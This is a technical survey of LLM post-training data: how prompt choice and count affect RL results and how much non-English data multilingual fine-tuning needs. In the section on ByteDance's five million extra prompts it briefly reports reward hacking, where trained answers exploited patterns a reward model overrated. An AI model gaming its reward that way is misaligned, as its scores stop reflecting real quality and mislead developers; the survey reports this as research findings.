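Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. The useful prompts are therefore the ones the model gets right only some of the time, and the set of useful prompts changes as the model improves.

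### More answers, better scores or more prompts

A developer with more computing power can have the model write more answers to each prompt, use a larger reward model, or add prompts. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tried all three on GLM4-9B, a model from China's Zhipu AI that they had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They increased the batch size along with the number of answers, so every run made the same number of parameter updates. The table gives results for PPO, and the average covers mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

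| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before RL) | – | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| 9B | 4 | 51.4 | 52.3 |
| 9B | 16 | 52.8 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 16 added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. With 4 answers, switching from the small reward model to the large one added 1.2 points. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese conversation, the small reward model did better, and using 16 answers per prompt lowered the score. The team suspects that the large reward model fitted noise in the preference data.

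Hou and colleagues followed reinforcement learning on a single pool of more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose throughout training, but scores on mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then barely changed. Because the study didn't compare pools of different sizes, it can't show whether the cause was a shortage of useful prompts or the limits of the reward model, though Hou and colleagues lean towards the reward model. Larger models also gained less from reinforcement learning. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4% for the 9B model and 1.9% for a 200B one.

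### Five million extra prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found the same limit at ByteDance on a much larger scale. They had a million prompts and collected five million more, covering mathematics, programming, creative writing and other tasks. Training on all six million did not improve results, and test scores started to fall after about 3,500 steps.

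The team traced the failure to the scoring. Its main reward model compared each answer with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known solution. For other tasks, it was the best of several answers from the SFT model. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which would mean that they were better than the references. But when people read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and full of patterns that the reward model overrated. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it drives overoptimisation.

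The second bottleneck was that the answers steadily became less varied. Without a known solution for comparison, the reward model could distinguish answers that differed a lot in wording but not those that differed slightly. Shen and colleagues argue that a model trained on such scores learns the coarse differences first, its answers become alike, and it then has little left to learn from.

Their remedy, Pre-PPO, uses the scores from this first run to choose prompts. They adjusted the scores within each subject, kept the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts (roughly 500,000), and added them to the original million. They also trained on programming first, then added mathematics, then everything else. Together, these changes raised the overall score on the harder of their two test sets, compared with training on the original million alone, from 23.9 to 25.1 for a model of about 25 billion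 parameters and from 34.0 to 35.4 for one of about 150 billion. For the larger model, selection by itself accounted for 1.1 of the 1.4 points. Human judges also rated the result higher, at 67.6 against 64.4.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%. The team didn't report a run with a random 10%, so some of the benefit may come from adding fewer prompts rather than from choosing the right ones. But another measurement supports the diagnosis, because prompts evidently stay useful for longer when the scoring is harder to game. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks that a program could check, until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model had a known solution, and until about step 2,100 on tasks where it had none.

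### Training on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics. Each training run used only one problem, taken from a pool of 1,209.

To choose a problem, they first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps and recorded how often it solved each problem in each pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied from pass to pass. In the top-ranked problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the wind speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

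Writing the rule as $P = kAV^3$ gives $k = 4/(2 \times 8^3) = 1/256$. Then $V^3 = 32 \times 256/4 = 2048$, so $V$ is about 12.7. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The problem also isn't hard for the model, which answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in another 6% before any training.

Training on one problem reduces the amount of data needed but not the computing power. Each training step used 128 copies of the sail problem, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy. The model performed best after 1,540 steps, when it had answered the problem about 1.6 million times.

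The next table shows accuracy on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH test set) and the average over six mathematics tests. It includes the most important controls.

| What the model was given | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the base model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem as a worked example in the prompt, without training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| 20 steps of training with a bonus for varied output and no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
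| The sail problem, with a reward for any readable final answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Only the last step of the sail problem (the cube root of 2048) | 65.4% | 30.0% |
| The sail problem, with a reward for the stored answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| A geometry problem, the best single problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| All 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

Training on one problem helped nearly as much as training on the whole pool, but most of the gain on MATH500 has little to do with learning mathematics. Training on the sail problem raised the score by 36.8 points, and rewarding any readable final answer, right or wrong, raised it by 29.4. The base model put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time, and around 40% of its responses ended in endless repetition. Training on all 1,209 problems fixed the same faults, so a similar share of its gain comes from fixing them.

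The rest of the improvement depended on rewarding the right answer and on using a problem with several steps. Training on the full sail problem raised the six-test average by 5.8 points more than rewarding answers only for being readable, while training on the cube root alone raised it by less than one point more.

Wang and colleagues also changed the stored answer, this time reporting the best MATH500 score each run reached. The correct value of 12.7 gave 73.4%, about the same as the 74.8% for 12.8. Changing the answer to 4, which is wrong but which the model sometimes guessed and was rewarded for, gave 57.0%. This was worse than the 64.4% from a huge number that the model never guessed, and so was never rewarded for.

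Choosing the problem carefully mattered less than the ranking procedure suggests. The team trained on each of 14 problems separately, including some from the bottom of the ranking, and 12 of them raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. With the other two, the model earned almost no reward because it almost never produced the stored answer. One problem's stored answer was wrong, and the other problem was too difficult.

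Most of the gain came by step 60, when the model reached 69.8% on MATH500; by step 1,860 it had reached 74.0%. Before step 100, it was already solving the sail problem nearly every time, so GRPO's advantages should have been zero and learning should have stopped. Learning continued because the usual training setup includes a small bonus for varied output, which caused occasional mistakes. After about 1,400 steps, the model's written reasoning on the sail problem became gibberish in several languages surrounding the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

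### One problem for many subjects

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a single problem can help a model outside mathematics. They used strong language models to write problems that combine physics, chemistry and biology, and picked the one that called for the widest range of mathematical skills. The task is to calculate how many photons of violet light would carry enough energy to break all the hydrogen bonds between the strands of a short piece of DNA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, on this problem for 140 steps, with 2,048 answers per step.

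| Training for Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Physics | Average of eight subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| None, but with one worked algebra problem in the prompt | 21.4 | 10.9 | 19.4 |
| MATH, about 8,000 problems | 37.2 | 12.8 | 19.5 |
| LIMR, 1,389 problems selected from MATH | 38.0 | 11.6 | 25.0 |
| One prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 29.2 |
| The DNA problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 30.8 |

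Training on the DNA problem worked about as well as training on the larger sets in mathematics, and better in other subjects. But the larger sets contain only mathematics, and Li and colleagues report that models trained on them overfitted and got worse at other subjects. The experiment therefore shows that long training on mathematics problems can be a poor way to teach general reasoning. It didn't compare the DNA problem with thousands of problems from many subjects, which would be a fairer test.

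In the second row, showing the base model one worked problem tripled its average score. Much of its low baseline score therefore came from failing to answer in the expected way.

The DNA problem, like the sail problem, has a wrong stored answer. The 30 bonds need 600 kilojoules per mole, and two photons supply 598.5, so the answer should be 3, not 2. Neither mistake stopped the training from working, presumably because the model could reach each stored answer by sensible reasoning and a little rounding.

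### Drawing out existing skills

Both teams conclude that RL mostly draws out abilities that the model acquired in pretraining. A single problem can hardly teach number theory or chemistry, so this must be at least partly right. If it is, the size of the gain should depend on the model more than on the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with other models, again using the sail problem and the six-test average:

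| Starting model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

The near-tie between one problem and 1,209 holds for the two Qwen base models for mathematics. For the others, one problem gave around three-fifths of the gain from 1,209, and Llama gained little from either. That may be because the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions, and so had fewer formatting faults to fix, rather than because of its model family. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B behaved much like Llama, rising from 35.6 to 38.2 with the full pool. The team also ranked the problems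 using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have favoured that model.

Results with spurious rewards, which have little connection to correctness, are another reason for caution. When the team replaced 90% of the pool's stored answers with random wrong ones, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B still rose from 17.6 to 31.2. The bonus for varied output, used without any reward, raised the same model's MATH500 score by 27 points, but Llama's by only 7 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's by 6. Because this model can improve that much without a meaningful reward, its improvement is weak evidence of the prompts' value. Claims about tiny prompt sets need to hold for several models before a developer relies on them.

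A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran this test with Qwen3-4B on 90 problems from the AIME competition. With one attempt, the base model solved 7.7% and a version trained on mathematics with RLVR solved 14.3%. With 32 attempts, they solved 33.3% and 38.9%. The trained model went from solving nearly twice as many problems as the base model to solving about a sixth more, as the theory predicts, but a gap of 5.6 percentage points remained. On the 2026 exam alone, the base model overtook the trained model at 32 attempts, by 36.7% to 30.0%, a difference of only two problems.

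### Mathematics prompts and chat prompts

Developers usually score answers to mathematics prompts with a program that checks them and answers to chat prompts with a reward model, so it is hard to tell whether the prompts or the scoring caused a result. Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts from one source, which was either MATH, web questions on many academic subjects, or UltraFeedback's chat prompts. Each run used the same PPO settings for 60 steps, with about 61,000 answers in total. HumanEval tests programming, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test conversation.

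| Training for Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT on 5,000 mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT on 5,000 conversations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| RL: mathematics prompts, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| RL: mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
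| RL: web questions, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| RL: web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| RL: chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of prompts and scoring method made little difference to performance in mathematics and programming. Chat prompts raised MATH500 scores almost as much as mathematics prompts did, although only 4.4% of them concerned mathematics. Conversation scores depended on both choices. AlpacaEval 2 scores were 35 or below with scoring by checking answers, but with a reward model they rose as the prompts became more open-ended. The same pattern appeared with an 8B version of Qwen3. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct also gained most in conversation from chat prompts, rising from 20.8 to 35.1, but none of its runs raised its MATH500 score by more than about 4 points.

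A developer can get most of the benefit of both mathematics and chat prompts by mixing them. Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and scoring responses to both with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.3 to 54.0 and left MATH500 at about 79.

The poor results of the two SFT runs don't show that demonstrations are worth less than RL prompts. Three passes over 5,000 demonstrations gave the model 15,000 answers to train on, a quarter as many as the RL runs used. The mathematics demonstrations also raised the AIME score from 7.7 to 14.8, slightly above the score of any of the team's RL runs with the 4B model, so the model trained on them improved on hard problems while getting worse at easier ones.

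### One thousand, three thousand and five thousand

The team then varied the number of chat prompts, making 15 passes over each set, so larger sets also meant more training steps. The table includes two earlier checkpoints from the run with 5,000 prompts to help separate the effect of more prompts from that of more steps.

| Chat prompts | Training steps | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
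| 1,000 | 15 | 34.8 | 76.4 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 42.4 | 77.0 |
| 5,000 | 40 | 45.1 | 78.8 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 61.2 | 79.2 |

Mathematics scores were close to their final level after 1,000 prompts, while conversation scores kept improving. But the model trained on 3,000 prompts did at least as well after 30 steps as the one trained on 5,000 prompts did after 40, so longer training may explain much or all of the rise from 34.8 to 61.2. A 60-step run on 1,000 prompts would settle the question, but the team doesn't report one.

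The final jump from 45.1 to 61.2 is also probably smaller than it looks. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length, and without that adjustment the three checkpoints' scores rose much more steadily, from 46.5 to 58.4 to 68.8. The scores also depend on the judge, which was Qwen2-72B for most of them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the final model scored 21.9, though it still beat the models trained on checked answers by a wide margin.

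General-Reasoner, an earlier project, trained the same 4B base model on about 230,000 prompts, 46 times as many. Yin and colleagues put its training at about 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 27 for each of their runs. Their run on web questions with checked answers is the closest match, because it used questions from General-Reasoner's collection and the same checking model. General-Reasoner scored 77.0 on MATH500 and 85.4 on HumanEval, and the smaller run scored 77.6 and 84.2.

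The larger project did better on harder tests, scoring 16.1 against 12.1 on AIME and 50.0 against 38.9 on GPQA. The GPQA gap is unreliable, since the small run had scored 53.5 at an earlier checkpoint. The AIME gap is more convincing and suggests that a large prompt set and long training still help on problems the model can rarely solve. The two projects also used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the prompts.

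### Generating tasks by program

Public recipes still use far more than 5,000 prompts. The recipe for each Olmo 3 model, for example, uses over 100,000. Developers increasingly have models or programs create the tasks, and since a program that makes puzzles can supply as many as anyone wants, the limit becomes how varied the tasks are.

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the puzzle-making programs. They call each program an environment. It generates puzzles at five levels of difficulty, turns each one into a question, and checks the answer. One environment, for example, fills a grid with random numbers, asks for the cheapest path from one corner to the other, and computes the true minimum to compare with the model's answer. The procedure has four main steps:

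1. Collect about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and have the model write eight environments for each.
2. Have the model review the code and the questions, revise any environment with faults, and discard it if it fails again.
3. Generate puzzles from each surviving environment and have the model attempt them.
4. Discard environments in which the harder levels aren't reliably harder, which also removes those that are trivial or impossible.

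The team generated 16,000 puzzles from the remaining 418 environments. Training Qwen2.5-7B Instruct on these puzzles raised its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its score on school mathematics (GSM8K) rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, although the team had added no mathematics dataset.

Checking answers with code was important. When He and colleagues instead had Claude solve each puzzle in words and used its solutions as the stored answers, the score on BIG-Bench Hard was only 68.8%. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model can write reliable checks for puzzles it would often get wrong.

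The team also varied the number of environments while keeping the total at about 16,000 puzzles. The model scored 75.2% with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100, and 71.2% with 25. Using 400 clearly worked best, but 25 did better than 100, and each result comes from a single random choice of environments. Some of the keywords came from showing Claude sample problems from BIG-Bench Hard itself, so a larger collection was more likely to include puzzles resembling the test, which may account for part of its advantage.

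## How much non-English data does supervised fine-tuning need?

For conversation, a few hundred demonstrations in one or two languages besides English can be enough if the pretraining text covered the languages people will use. For mathematics, a small model can keep improving as the number of demonstrations per language grows into the thousands. In languages nearly absent from pretraining, no mixture of fine-tuning languages has yet produced good answers.

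### English-only data and language confusion

Ouyang and colleagues show that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages despite its mostly English training data. In their example, the 175B model followed a French prompt for a short story in French about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 had presumably learned French in pretraining, since about 7% of the documents were in languages other than English, according to *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023). The prompt also specified the language of the story, which may have helped. At other times, InstructGPT answered non-English instructions in English.

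Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, call this error language confusion. It can affect a whole reply, one line or a single word. Their test has 2,600 prompts in 15 languages, where the model should answer in the language of the prompt, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. A program called fastText identifies the language of each line, and a separate check looks for stray words. The two main scores are the line-level and word-level pass rates:

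$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

$R$ is the set of all replies, $E_L$ is the set of replies with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ is the set with at least one stray word. Suppose 20 of 100 replies contain a line in the wrong language and 4 of the other 80 contain a stray word. The LPR is then 80% and the WPR is 76/80, or 95%. Because the WPR excludes replies with a line in the wrong language, a model that answers nearly everything in English can still have a WPR close to 100%. The test covers at most the first 100 tokens of each reply, so it misses later mistakes.

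Newer papers use similar names for different quantities. In *TLPO* (2026), the word pass rate is the share of all words that are in the right script. If 20 of 100 replies, each 100 words long, contain one word in the wrong script, the share of replies without an error is 80%, but the word pass rate in *TLPO* is 99.8%. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) averages error rates over tokens, lines or whole responses. Pass rates from different papers are often not comparable for this reason.

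Fine-tuning on English can make language confusion much worse. On prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, Meta's Llama 2 70B base model had an LPR of 98.5%, while Meta's instruction-tuned version had an LPR of 6.0%. The base model almost always stayed in the right language, but it wasn't necessarily more useful, since base models often fail to answer the question.

To test whether English data was the cause, Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Command R, a 35B model from their company, Cohere. They used either English demonstrations alone or the same demonstrations plus enough multilingual ones to make up 10% of the total.

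| Command R base model | LPR, answering in the prompt's language | WPR, answering in the prompt's language | LPR, English prompt asking for another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English demonstrations | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| 90% English, 10% other languages | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |

The multilingual demonstrations nearly eliminated lines in the wrong language when the model had to answer in the language of the prompt. They made the training set only about a tenth larger, and that increase in size can't plausibly explain a gain of 20 points. The base model reached 99.0% without fine-tuning when the prompt contained five worked examples in languages other than the one being tested. The base model could already write in the right language, and the English demonstrations had made it less likely to do so.

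The extra languages didn't reduce stray words or help when an English prompt asked for a reply in another language. In the second case, Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the ability to follow English instructions matters most, and models learned that from either set.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Llama 3 8B often switched to English, while a version fine-tuned on many languages almost never did. Each training prompt and its answer also have to be in the same language. *CC-Tuning* (2025) describes an earlier method that often paired a prompt in one language with an answer in another, and the resulting model frequently replied in the wrong language.

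### Why stray words appear

A model usually picks each token at random from its most likely candidates. Marchisio and colleagues examined nine points where Command R wrongly switched from Chinese to English, and found that it was choosing among 3.6 candidates on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0, which makes the model always take the most likely token, raised Command R's WPR from 86.5% to 97.2%.

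That won't fix every case, because the wrong-language token is sometimes the likeliest. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, found that this was true for 57% of the switches they studied in Qwen3 8B. A token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so a suitable word was nearly always available. They trace part of the problem to how the model scores token $i$:

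$$\text{logit}_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos(h, e_i)$$

Here $h$ is a vector that represents the text so far, and $e_i$ is a vector for the token. A token scores highly if its vector points in nearly the same direction as $h$, but also if its vector is long. Suppose the right word has a cosine of 0.32 and a length of 1.0, and a Chinese word has a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 1.2. The Chinese word scores higher, 0.36 to 0.32 before multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$.

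In Qwen3 8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues point out that this difference can't be the whole explanation, because models also confuse English with Chinese, and the tokens of both languages tend to have long vectors.

Leading models made few of these errors by 2025. On a translation test into languages such as Arabic and Thai, GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.57% of its responses and unwanted Latin letters into 0.67%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 0% and 0.35%. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B did worse, at 2.27% and 5.07%.

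### Languages in the pretraining text

Demonstrations in one language can help with another only if the base model has some command of both. Kew and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, about 90% of them English. After fine-tuning on several languages, the model gave more helpful answers in languages with between 0.2 billion (Slovenian) and 3.4 billion (German) pretraining tokens. Slovenian made up only 0.01% of the total. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, whose shares are unknown but probably tiny, the answers were mostly nonsense. The 70B version did better in those three languages, but still poorly.

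In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two base models of similar size on the same 10,000 English demonstrations. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5. In English, Cohere's Aya 23 7B scored 4.19 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.05. In Arabic, Aya scored 3.31 and Llama scored 1.44. The team suspects that Llama did worse in Arabic because its pretraining included less multilingual text.

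A language's share of the pretraining text is a poor guide to how much training on it helps with other languages. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on one language at a time. The correlation between a language's share of the pretraining documents and the model's average score in other languages was 0.22, which could easily be due to chance with only 11 languages. Similarity between languages didn't predict transfer either. Slovak and Czech speakers can largely understand each other, but in a test with seven Slavic languages, Slovak demonstrations helped with Czech less than demonstrations in any other language did.

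### Translated tests and model judges

A model judge such as GPT-3.5 can give a good grade to an English reply to a German question, so Kew and colleagues automatically give the lowest grade to any reply in the wrong language. Shimabucoro and colleagues do the same with GPT-4o as the judge. This is sensible, since such a reply may be useless to the person who asked, but it makes low scores ambiguous. Llama's 1.44 in Arabic may mean that it gave bad answers or that it gave decent answers in English.

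A model can also win head-to-head comparisons just by writing in the right language. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small multilingual model built at Cohere. Early in development, the model won over 90% of Welsh comparisons with Google's Gemma 3 4B simply because it could produce Welsh text, whatever the quality. The team switched to grading each answer separately for accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency.

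Shaham and colleagues checked their judge, a larger PaLM 2 model, against human judgments. The two agreed on 79.5% of English answers, 77% of Spanish, 76.5% of Russian and 75% of Hebrew. Agreement was respectable and similar across these four languages, but the study didn't check the judge in the lower-resource languages it also graded, such as Swahili and Estonian.

Translation can adds errors. Salamanca and colleagues found that machine translation especially damaged programming questions, so they removed the code, translated the remaining text and then put the code back. For school mathematics, they used a corrected version of MGSM, the usual multilingual test, because translation errors can make a model look worse in one language than another.

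Translation can also bias a comparison between languages in the fine-tuning data (seen) and languages outside it (unseen). In Shimabucoro and colleagues' mathematics test, people had translated the problems for all the seen languages, but the team used Google Translate for the three unseen ones, Arabic, Korean and Portuguese. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from differences in translation quality.

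### Replacing English examples

One way to measure the value of other languages is to replace some of the English training data while keeping the total size the same. Shaham and colleagues started with 4,640 English demonstrations, 1,000 from LIMA and the rest from the OpenAssistant collection, and used Google Translate to translate them into 11 other languages. Each mixture contained every demonstration in exactly one language. For each test language, the judge compared a model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on all 4,640 demonstrations in that language, so a score of 50% means a draw.

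Replacing about 40 English demonstrations with ones in other languages, fewer than four per language, substantially improved the scores in those languages. The model got worse in English as the share of English demonstrations shrank. With all 12 languages in equal shares, the model did at least about as well as the single-language models in 8 of the 12, despite having only a twelfth as many demonstrations in each.

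The benefit extended to unseen languages. When the team added only Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili, about 40 examples were again enough to improve six other languages, including Hebrew, Hindi and Chinese. The team then divided a fixed number of demonstrations equally among one to six languages. The average score on unseen languages rose with each added language, reached almost 50% with four, and then levelled off.

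Kew and colleagues worked with Llama 2 7B, a base model with far less multilingual pretraining. They began with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French, in that order. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 6.

Including 200 Spanish conversations greatly improved grades in all but the three languages with the least pretraining text. Grades stopped rising once the fine-tuning set contained three languages, with 400 of its 3,200 conversations not in English. Grades were about as high in languages absent from the set as in those it included, and English grades didn't fall. With Llama 2 70B, two languages were usually enough. Replacing the original non-English conversations with translations of the English ones made no significant difference, so new topics in the Spanish or Russian conversations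 don't explain the gains.

The improvement was limited to certain tasks. Sentence simplification followed the same pattern as conversation, and in some languages the models got slightly better at finding an answer in a passage. They did not improve consistently on multiple-choice questions or on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

Kew and colleagues suggest that a little multilingual data teaches the model to answer in the language of the question. This fits the pattern of which tasks improved, since the rule makes no difference when the answer is a letter such as "C", which is the same in any language. If so, part of the jump in helpfulness probably comes from replies that no longer receive the automatic lowest grade for being in the wrong language.

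That explanation doesn't work for PaLM 2. Shaham and colleagues read their models' answers and found them consistently in the language of the instruction, even after fine-tuning on a single language. The 40 examples must have improved the answers in some other way, or at least changed them in a way the judge preferred.

### Adding to the English examples

Developers seldom have to give up English data to add other languages, so Shimabucoro and colleagues kept 10,000 English examples in every set and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They trained separate models for conversation, summarisation and mathematics. The table shows separate averages of their per-language results for the four added languages and for three languages that were not in the fine-tuning data.

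| Base model | Added per language | Conversation: English | Conversation: seen | Conversation: unseen | Maths: English | Maths: seen | Maths: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 7B | 0 | 4.19 | 3.62 | 3.49 | 50% | 23% | 20% |
| Aya 7B | 400 | 4.18 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 51% | 38% | 29% |
| Aya 7B | 5,000 | 4.26 | 3.81 | 3.70 | 56% | 46% | 29% |
| Aya 35B | 0 | 4.58 | 4.21 | 4.22 | 76% | 61% | 59% |
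| Aya 35B | 400 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.31 | 77% | 65% | 64% |
| Aya 35B | 5,000 | 4.49 | 4.24 | 4.30 | 79% | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 4.05 | 2.61 | 1.89 | 58% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 4.08 | 2.82 | 2.06 | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 4.05 | 3.12 | 2.36 | 63% | 41% | 32% |

For Aya 7B, conversation scores levelled off at 400 examples per language, or 1,600 in all, and unseen languages gained nearly as much as seen ones. Mathematics scores didn't peak until 5,000 examples per language, though the first 400 gave about two-thirds of the improvement in the seen languages. The remaining 4,600 didn't improve scores in the unseen languages, whose average stayed between 29% and 33%. After the first few hundred examples, the model seems to have been learning mathematics specifically in the seen languages.

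The 13-fold figure depends on the base model. With Llama, the first 100 mathematics examples per language raised the average over all eight languages from 19% to 40%, and after that it moved between 39% and 45% without a clear trend. At 35B, English alone was nearly enough for both conversation and mathematics. (The drop to 57% at 5,000 examples is due mostly to Spanish, which fell from 67% to 44% between one run and the next.)

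Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The team trained Aya 7B on the 10,000 English conversations three times, as the starting point for three series, and the average grades were 3.64, 3.74 and 3.71. The peak in the main series was 3.88, so the improvement is probably real, but it may be closer to 0.15 than 0.25.

The other two series show that the choice of languages can matter too. One added only Spanish and French, and the other only Japanese and Chinese. Neither added Arabic or Korean. With 5,000 Japanese and 5,000 Chinese conversations, the grade rose from 3.33 to 3.62 for Arabic and from 3.52 to 3.75 for Korean. With Spanish and French, Arabic fell from 3.45 to 3.24 and Korean barely changed. The team concludes that languages in non-Latin scripts need training data in non-Latin scripts, at least for conversation. In mathematics, Spanish and French worked at least as well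 as Japanese and Chinese.

Training on all three tasks together made the results less predictable. Aya 7B's average in mathematics fluctuated between 12% and 34% as the team added data. Aya 35B improved from 59% with English alone to 69%, and more than half of that gain came from Spanish, which rose from 27% to 73%. So even a 35B model fine-tuned only on English can do badly in a well-resourced language.

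### One added language in 220 runs

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) varied the number of languages instead of the number of examples in each. They used five base models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 22 mixtures of up to ten languages for each of two tasks, a total of 220 runs.

The first task was school mathematics, with 10,000 examples per language. The second was API calling, in which the model reads a request and writes a command for another program, such as a calculator. This task had about 3,000 examples per language, and an answer counted as correct only if every part of the command matched. In both tasks, adding a language meant adding a full translation of the English set.

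The table shows the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the team added one language to the English data. The last column shows how often the bilingual model outscored the English-only one.

| Language of the test | API calling | Mathematics | Bilingual model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.27 | +8.4 | 87.5% |
| Other non-English languages | +3.38 | +1.6 | 74.4% |
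| English | +0.88 | +3.4 | 75.0% |

The large gain in the added language is expected, and for API calling, part of it may come from learning the format. In the translated commands, the names of programs and settings stay in English, but some of the values are translated. A model trained only on English examples cannot learn which values to translate, and one mistake makes the whole command wrong.

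The gains in English are more interesting but less certain. The mathematics test has 250 problems, so the 3.4-point gain is eight or nine problems, and the 0.88-point gain in API calling is three or four of 399 commands. The 75% win rate comes from 40 comparisons, but these involve only ten English-only models, one for each combination of base model and task. Each is used in four comparisons, so one unlucky English-only run would give the bilingual models four wins. The team's 95% confidence interval of 59.8% to 85.8% is therefore probably too narrow.

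With more than two languages in the fine-tuning data, accuracy mostly rose or stayed level. It kept improving for longer in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, where it levelled off. The one clear exception was the 0.6B model, which got slightly worse at API calling beyond four or five languages.

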